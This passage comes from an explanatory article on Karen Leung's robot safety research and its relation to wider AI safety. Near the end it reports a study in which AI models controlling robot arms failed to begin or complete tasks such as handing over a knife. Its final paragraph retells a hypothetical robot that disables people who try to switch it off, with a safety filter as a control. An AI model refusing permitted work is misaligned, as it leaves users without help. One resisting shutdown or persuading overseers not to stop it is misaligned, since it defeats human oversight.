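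They compared the concepts over a grid of situations, looking two seconds ahead. The worst-case game marked 10.9 percent of the grid as unsafe, and the learned concept marked 9.8 percent. The worst-case game can treat a car driving alongside in the next lane as unsafe, while the learned concept's unsafe region is narrower, as one would expect if drivers mostly stay in their lanes. Two simpler concepts, one in which both cars brake hard and one in which both keep their velocity, marked 2.5 and 2.8 percent of the grid as unsafe even though the robot could always escape from those states, compared with 0.15 percent for the learned concept.

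The gain was much smaller in the closest encounters on a real road. The team scored recordings from the US 101 highway in Los Angeles, which contain no collisions. A negative score means that a driver behaving as badly as the concept allows could force a crash. The lowest score was −0.38 with the worst-case game and −0.37 with the learned concept, and the fifth-percentile scores were 0.24 and 0.23. At the median, the learned concept was slightly more relaxed, scoring 4.17 against 4.04. Leung and colleagues describe it as a hybrid that resembles the worst-case game near danger and the constant-velocity assumption elsewhere. That pattern may be sensible, but it only modestly supports their claim that the learned concept is less conservative, and they did not test whether a car using it would drive better.

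### Drivers outside the learned limits

A guarantee based on typical behaviour can fail when somebody does something unusual. The drivers in the 2020 vehicle trials swerved at the robot on purpose, and limits learned from careful drivers could exclude such swerves. In the braking illustration, an engineer whose recordings show nobody braking harder than 5 m/s² would choose the 10-metre gap, and the first emergency stop at 8 m/s² would end in a crash. Real recordings are likely to lack such extreme behaviour because near-collisions are rare. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance no longer holds if a driver breaks the learned condition. They suggest a separate detector for unusual behaviour, but it would have to warn the robot early enough for it to react.

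A regulator's fixed limit fails in the same way when the car ahead exceeds it. But RSS has an advantage because everyone can see its limits beforehand, argue about them and test cars against them, whereas a company's learned limits may change with its next dataset. RSS also allows different values for wet or icy roads, though learned limits can vary more finely, with speed and position. The approaches are compatible, since a regulator could use learned limits as evidence when choosing fixed ones.

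Leung wants to produce the missing data. In 2021 she and her co-authors proposed asking people how safe a situation was, whether the drivers acted acceptably and what they should have done instead, since recordings show only what happened. Sprague (2025), in *Karen Leung wins NSF CAREER Award to build autonomous systems*, reports that Leung's new project will develop methods for generating data on how people behave "at the edge of safe interaction". In an interview with the robotics society IEEE RAS, *Karen explores how humans and robots can safely and effectively interact*, Leung described a similar aim for both training and testing.

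The 2022 method accepts unsafe examples as well as safe ones, so it could use such data directly, and the data would help locate the limits of what drivers do. The data would be less useful for estimating how often drivers exceed those limits, because researchers would have deliberately chosen dangerous situations. In a simulator, people might also brake and swerve differently than they would if their lives were at stake.

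### Caution and fluency

In April 2024, Leung wrote that keeping robots at a safe distance from people is "at odds with fluent interactions". Roboticists call an interaction fluent when people and robots move around one another smoothly, without hesitation or needless detours. But she pointed out that people avoid collisions seamlessly even in crowds, and proposed that fluent motion can itself make an interaction safer.

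Her evidence was a planner for robots that meet pedestrians. In *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, Geldenbott and Leung (2024) start from the observation that people share the work of avoiding one another. A robot that shows early which side it will pass on gives the other person time to do their part. They call such motion legible, because an observer can infer the robot's intention from it, and proactive, because the robot acts before it has to.

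The planner looks 2.5 seconds ahead in 0.1-second steps and chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, which includes control effort and distance from the goal. A markup factor μ multiplies the cost at step t by μ^t. With μ = 1.05, a turn at the end of the plan adds about 3.4 times as much to the total cost as the same turn at the start, so the robot turns early.

An inconvenience budget limits how far the robot will go out of its way:

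(c(plan) − c(ideal)) / c(ideal) ≤ 0.2

The ideal plan is what the robot would follow with nobody around, and the score c combines path length, changes in velocity and the distance left to the goal. The robot may therefore accept a plan that scores up to 20 percent worse than the ideal, but it may not swerve wildly or give up on its goal to let someone pass. To predict the person's response, the planner works out a path for the robot, then the person's best response to it, then a new path for the robot, and repeats this for three rounds.

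In simulated encounters, a robot and a person approached each other almost head-on, each heading for a point 10 metres ahead. With the new planner, they always stayed at least 1 metre apart. With a standard planner that did not anticipate the person's response, they came closer in a few cases, even though it was penalised more than six times as heavily for this. A reachability controller that assumed the person would keep a constant velocity often froze, and the person had to swerve around the robot. A planner that used the same rounds of prediction as the new one, but without the markup or the budget, performed about as well on average, although in one example the person swayed from side to side before passing. The markup and budget mainly made the results more consistent or divided the effort more evenly.

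These results support Leung's claim only for people who cooperate, because every simulated person was trying to avoid a collision. Someone looking at a phone would gain nothing from the robot's early turn. The planner also treats the inconvenience budget as a strict limit and the 1-metre distance as a soft one, so when no plan satisfies both, the robot stays within its budget and comes within 1 metre of the person. Geldenbott and Leung suggest adding a safety filter, such as the 2020 reachability controller, but did not test one. They also had a person walk through a first-person simulation while the planner updated 10 times a second on a laptop. This showed that the planner was fast enough, but they give no safety figures from those runs.

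Robots may also treat real people differently from simulated ones. *LEASH* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models as controllers of robot arms. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved people. On a physical robot, those two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all failed to safely complete any trial of moving a cleaver around a hand or passing someone a small knife. In many trials, the arm never began the task. Refusing to move a cleaver near someone's hand isn't necessarily a fault, but a robot that cannot hand over a knife is of limited use in a kitchen.

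### A margin that follows uncertainty

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026), which Leung co-wrote, describes a robot whose caution varies from moment to moment. A simple controller steers towards the goal, and a safety filter changes its commands as little as possible. The filter applies a control barrier function (CBF) condition based on distance. Whether the condition holds depends on the person's next move, which the robot can only predict, so the filter requires the prediction to satisfy the condition by a margin λ.

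The team set λ using conformal risk control, which is related to the conformal prediction used in the embedding monitors but limits the average size of an error instead of how often one occurs. They compared predictions with the true outcomes in simulated encounters and chose the smallest λ for which the average error beyond λ stayed below about α = 0.01. They then trained a small neural network to estimate λ from the situation, so the robot leaves more room when a person is hard to predict.

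The resulting theorem covers a single time step. A quantity that is never negative and has a small average can only rarely be large, so a limit on the average error also limits the chance of a big one. Turning this into a guarantee requires a further margin on top of λ,

ε = (α + β)/γ

where γ is the accepted chance of becoming unsafe in the next step and β allows for differences between the calibration data and new situations. With α = 0.01, a 99 percent guarantee needs an ε of at least 1. For a robot and a person standing still, that alone would raise the minimum distance from 1 metre to about 1.4. The team's procedure for the running robot uses λ without ε, so the theorem does not directly cover it. Even a true 99 percent per step would leave considerable risk. Over the 80 steps of an eight-second encounter, more than half of all runs would include a violation if the steps were independent.

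The team ran 100 head-on encounters with one simulated person and 500 trials in crowds, using a pedestrian model trained on real recordings. MPPI is a planner that samples many action sequences.

| Method | Collisions, one person | Reached goal, one person | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF without a margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
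| Adaptive margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |
| MPPI | not tested | not tested | 34.4% | 77.6% |

The adaptive margin prevented most of the collisions that happened with no margin, but the robot used more control effort and more often ran out of time before reaching its goal. In the crowd, the robot collided less often with the adaptive margin than with the fixed one and reached its goal far more often, which fits Leung's view that safety and fluency can go together. With one person there was still a trade-off, since the fixed margin prevented every collision but the robot seldom got past.

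Gonzales and colleagues concede that the robot missed its 99 percent target, which they attribute to errors in the network that estimates λ. They also expect the method to do worse if people behave differently from those in the training data. The pedestrian recordings contained no robots, and putting one on the pavement could itself change how people behave.

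## Responsibility, trust and the relation to wider AI safety

In a March 2026 interview with IEEE RAS, Leung said that she wants robots to behave safely and also "to make humans feel safe around robots". A robot can frighten someone even while keeping its distance. One can identify a collision from geometry, she explained, but whether behaviour counts as safe also depends on context, social norms and personal preferences. The stated ultimate goal of the Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab is human trust in learning-enabled robots.

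Someone may be nervous around a robot that has never hit anyone, or relax and stop watching one that is about to fail. Trust helps only when it is warranted, so a measure of comfort can add to collision tests but can't replace them.

### The "safety landscape" project

Leung is studying these perceptions with an early-career (CAREER) grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The grant is $652,065 for June 2025 to May 2030, according to NSF's *CAREER* award record. She is examining what she calls the "safety landscape", meaning how context, earlier interactions and social norms affect people's sense of what is safe.

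Sprague describes the project as having three parts. One generates data on people at the limits of safe interaction. Another develops models that make encounters among several people and robots interpretable, for "regulatory approval and public trust". The third develops controllers that consider how a robot affects people's safety as well as its own. For instance, a delivery robot that stops suddenly in a corridor may avoid the person ahead but trip the one behind.

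Leung's team plans to deploy its algorithms at Harborview Medical Center, a Seattle hospital, where robots would have to move around patients, staff and equipment. The NSF record lists this plan under education and outreach, so the team may not intend it as a controlled trial. Regulators could use an interpretable model to see how far a robot relies on people to get out of its way, but they would still need evidence that people behave as the model predicts.

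In *Eye-tracking for tailored autonomy*, Sprague (2025) describes a smaller project by Leung and the accessibility researcher Anat Caspi, funded with $300,000 from NSF. Participants wear glasses that record where they look and hard hats with sensors that track their movement. The team uses the recordings to work out which objects each person treats as important for safety. An autonomous wheelchair might then learn whether its user prefers to pass close to pedestrians or keep well away from them, while still meeting core safety standards.

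Sprague's April 2025 account includes no results, and the team had not yet put the method on a wheelchair. People also look at things for reasons other than danger, so the team will need a way to tell worry from curiosity. A wheelchair that learns only from its user could also pass too close to pedestrians for their comfort.

### Dividing the work of avoiding a collision

When two people meet in a corridor, each usually gives way a little. Leung and her co-authors call this division of effort "responsibility allocation" and try to learn it from recordings.

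Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, started from a control barrier function b, which limits how fast two cars may approach danger. A worst-case controller has to keep within the limit by itself. Cosner and colleagues split the limit between the cars, so that each car i has its own condition:

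cᵢ + ½(d + α(b)) ≥ γᵢ

Here cᵢ is the effect of the car's control on the rate at which b changes, d is the rate at which b would change if neither car acted, and α(b) is the permitted rate of approach. The car's responsibility is γᵢ, which is zero for an even split and positive for a larger share. Because the two γ values must add to at least zero, adding the two conditions gives the ordinary limit for the pair, so the cars stay safe if both meet their own conditions.

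Suppose a robot and a person are walking towards each other, and the limit lets them close the gap at up to 2 metres per second. With an even split, each may walk at up to 1 m/s. If the robot's γ is 0.4 and the person's is −0.4, the robot may walk at up to 0.6 m/s and the person at up to 1.4 m/s. A robot that plans for the worst case, and allows for the person walking at 1.5 m/s, may go no faster than 0.5 m/s. Sharing responsibility therefore lets the robot move more freely, but if the person walks faster than 1.4 m/s, the pair can break the limit even though the robot has kept to its share.

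Cosner and colleagues learned γ from driving recordings made in Boston's Seaport district, part of the nuScenes dataset. A recording shows that a driver slowed down, but not whether the driver wanted to or had to. The team therefore looked for the largest γ values consistent with the recorded behaviour, which give the strictest rule the drivers would still have satisfied. The resulting network assigned more responsibility to a driver following another car than to the driver in front, and more to a driver waiting at a junction than to the one crossing.

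The team then used the learned rule as a safety filter in 120 simulated scenarios, with a planner they had made to accelerate too much. The car violated safety in 0.83 percent of cases, the same as with the worst-case rule, and covered 6 percent more distance. An even split gave slightly more distance but a violation rate of 2.5 percent. Those rates correspond to one and three scenarios out of 120, so the learned rule's safety advantage over an even split may be a difference of two scenarios.

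### Learning how far people depart from their plans

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, defined responsibility as a person's willingness to depart from what they would otherwise do. Leaving out two small technical terms, their model assumes that people choose the controls uᵢ that minimise

Σ γᵢ ‖uᵢ − uᵢ*‖²

while keeping within the barrier limit. The desired control uᵢ* is what person i would do if nobody else were there. The γ values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A large γ now means less responsibility, the reverse of the 2023 convention, because it makes departing from the plan more costly for that person.

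If the robot and the person in the corridor both have a desired speed of 1.5 m/s, they must slow down by a total of 1 m/s to stay within the limit of 2 m/s. With a γ of 0.8 for the robot and 0.2 for the person, the robot slows by 0.2 m/s and the person by 0.8 m/s. To learn γ from recordings, a program starts with estimates of the values, calculates what people would do, compares this with what they did and adjusts the estimates.

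Given artificial data for groups of two and six, the program recovered the γ values the team had used to generate it. The team then used recordings of pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. They built in the rule that exchanging the two cars must exchange their shares of responsibility, so the network could learn about both positions from one recording. When a faster car came from behind, the model gave the slower car a larger share, as the drivers had done. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, pairs differed in which car went first, and the model gave both drivers an equal share in every situation.

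The method also depends on knowing what people wanted to do, which Remy and colleagues had to estimate with formulas they wrote by hand. If someone in the corridor prefers to walk at 0.7 m/s but the model assumes a desired speed of 1.5 m/s, it will count their normal pace as slowing down a lot for others.

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) dealt with the conflicting recordings by learning a range of possible allocations, each with its own probability. The CAREER grant partly funded their paper, *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, which used five minutes of drone footage from one busy intersection. In an example with three cars, the model gave little responsibility to the first car to arrive and increasingly more to the last, as most drivers would expect.

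Nobody has measured the true γ values for real drivers, so the team could test the model only by how well it predicted where the cars would go. It did much better than a model that assumed every driver did what they wanted, but worse than a similar network that predicted the controls directly. Over one second, the direct network's predictions were off by more than a metre in 1.3 percent of cases, compared with about 9 to 10 percent for the responsibility models.

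Two of the five versions, including one that restricted γ in the same way as the 2024 method, gave every car the same share of responsibility in every scene. These two had the lowest average errors because most of the recorded cars were travelling at a nearly constant speed. A low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned how drivers share responsibility. The evidence that it has comes mainly from examples that match the researchers' intuition.

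### Custom and obligation

In 2024, Remy and colleagues wrote that their work could help design agents whose behaviour is "aligned with human values". Their method compares the model's controls with recorded ones, so it captures only the values that show in how people make room for one another. If drivers habitually did something unfair, a perfectly trained model would reproduce it.

Robots still have a good reason to copy custom. Cosner and colleagues point out that drivers can stay safe without explicit coordination because each assumes that the others will behave responsibly. A robot that followed a fairer rule that nobody expected could cause the collisions it was meant to prevent. But this is a reason to follow a custom only while other people follow it, and it does not show that the custom is right. In the simulator data, slower drivers made room for faster ones. An engineer could use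 this to predict what a slower driver will do without concluding that fast cars deserve priority.

The difference between how people drive and how they ought to drive matters most after a crash. Cosner and colleagues used their model to analyse a collision in which one car turned onto a road and another, already on the road, kept accelerating. They found the first driver irresponsible for merging, but held the second "ultimately culpable" because that driver broke the learned condition by more in the last moments. They acknowledge that this reading is subjective. Blaming a driver for departing from common practice assumes that people ought to follow that practice, which driving data cannot establish.

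Another approach starts from principles. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines responsibility for past outcomes in a way that satisfies stated properties, including fairness and consistency. People can debate such properties openly, but a robot cannot learn from a formal definition of fairness what the driver in the next lane expects. Engineers could use learned allocations to predict behaviour and explicit principles to judge it. Cosner and colleagues suggest adding traffic rules to the learning, which would be a step in this direction.

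Behaviour that everyone shares might be a safer guide than behaviour that varies from person to person. *Do as the Romans Do* (Chang, Win Kyi and colleagues, 2026), which Leung co-wrote, splits each agent's reward, the score it tries to maximise, into a part common to all agents and a part specific to that agent. In one test, simulated drivers preferred different lanes but all gained reward for going fast and avoiding crashes. A new driver trained on the common part alone lasted 37.9 steps on average, compared with 31.7 for one trained to imitate the others.

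All the tests took place in simulation, and the method requires each agent's reward, which engineers would have to infer for real people. Chang and colleagues argue that shared behaviour reflects competence, safety and local norms, but it can also reflect shared bad habits. If every driver in a city followed too closely, the method could count tailgating as part of the common reward.

### Assured autonomy and AI safety

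Leung's news page at the University of Washington lists her talks up to July 2025, and none has a title about catastrophic risk, advanced general AI or regulation. She takes no position on these subjects in her 2026 interview or her statements about the CAREER project. The closest she comes is the project's aim of helping with regulatory approval, which is not a view on what regulators should require. Other people have compared research like hers with research on the risks of advanced AI.

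Englander (2020), in *Talk*, described assured autonomy, which includes safety engineering for systems that use AI, as a much larger and more established field than AI safety. He found that, until recently, each field had taken little notice of closely related work in the other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI safety researchers went on to build their own channels for sharing knowledge. Some expect human-level AI so soon that they see little point in writing formal papers.

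Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked in both safety engineering and AI safety research, compared the two fields in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). Safety engineers set requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them. AI safety researchers, as Ward described them, worry more about what a very capable system would try to do. Ward used a list of shared problems from the AI company DeepMind to argue that the two fields could learn from each other.

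Robot safety and wider AI safety share the problem of specification, or saying exactly what a system should do. Ward's example was a social media program that maximises clicks and may learn to make its users more predictable. The robot rule that was meant to require a visit to A before B, but allowed either order, is a smaller example. Both fields also have to deal with conditions unlike those in the training data, such as a driver who brakes harder than anyone in the recordings. Both also need to monitor systems in use, as Embedding Temporal Logic does for robots with cameras.

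Through its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme, NSF asks for precise safety specifications and rigorous evidence for any learning-enabled system claimed to be safe. It has funded projects including one at Harvard on guarantees for generative AI and another, led from Illinois and South Carolina, on autonomous systems that learn.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to bring the standards of safety-critical engineering to advanced AI. They argue that developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety if it exceeds some level of risk or capability. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that checks the system against both. Leung's lane-swapping controller had similar parts on a small scale, with equations for two cars, a rule against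 collisions and a precomputed table for checking commands.

The comparison also shows why the proposal is hard to carry out. Engineers understand steering well, yet even the Stanford car's model got it wrong. Nobody has comparable equations for how millions of people will respond to a general-purpose model's advice, and many of the possible harms have no natural unit like metres of overlap. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* makes the related criticism that AI safety still lacks the basic science needed for a compelling safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about feasibility by arguing that several lines of research could plausibly produce such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive.

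Ward repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot told to fetch coffee disables anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. A filter between the robot's planner and its motors could block dangerous movements whatever the planner's goal, as long as the planner could not tamper with the filter or its sensors. The filter would not stop the robot from talking someone out of pressing the switch. A general-purpose model that works only through text or code has no motors for such a filter to control, so its developers would need another way to decide which outputs are dangerous.
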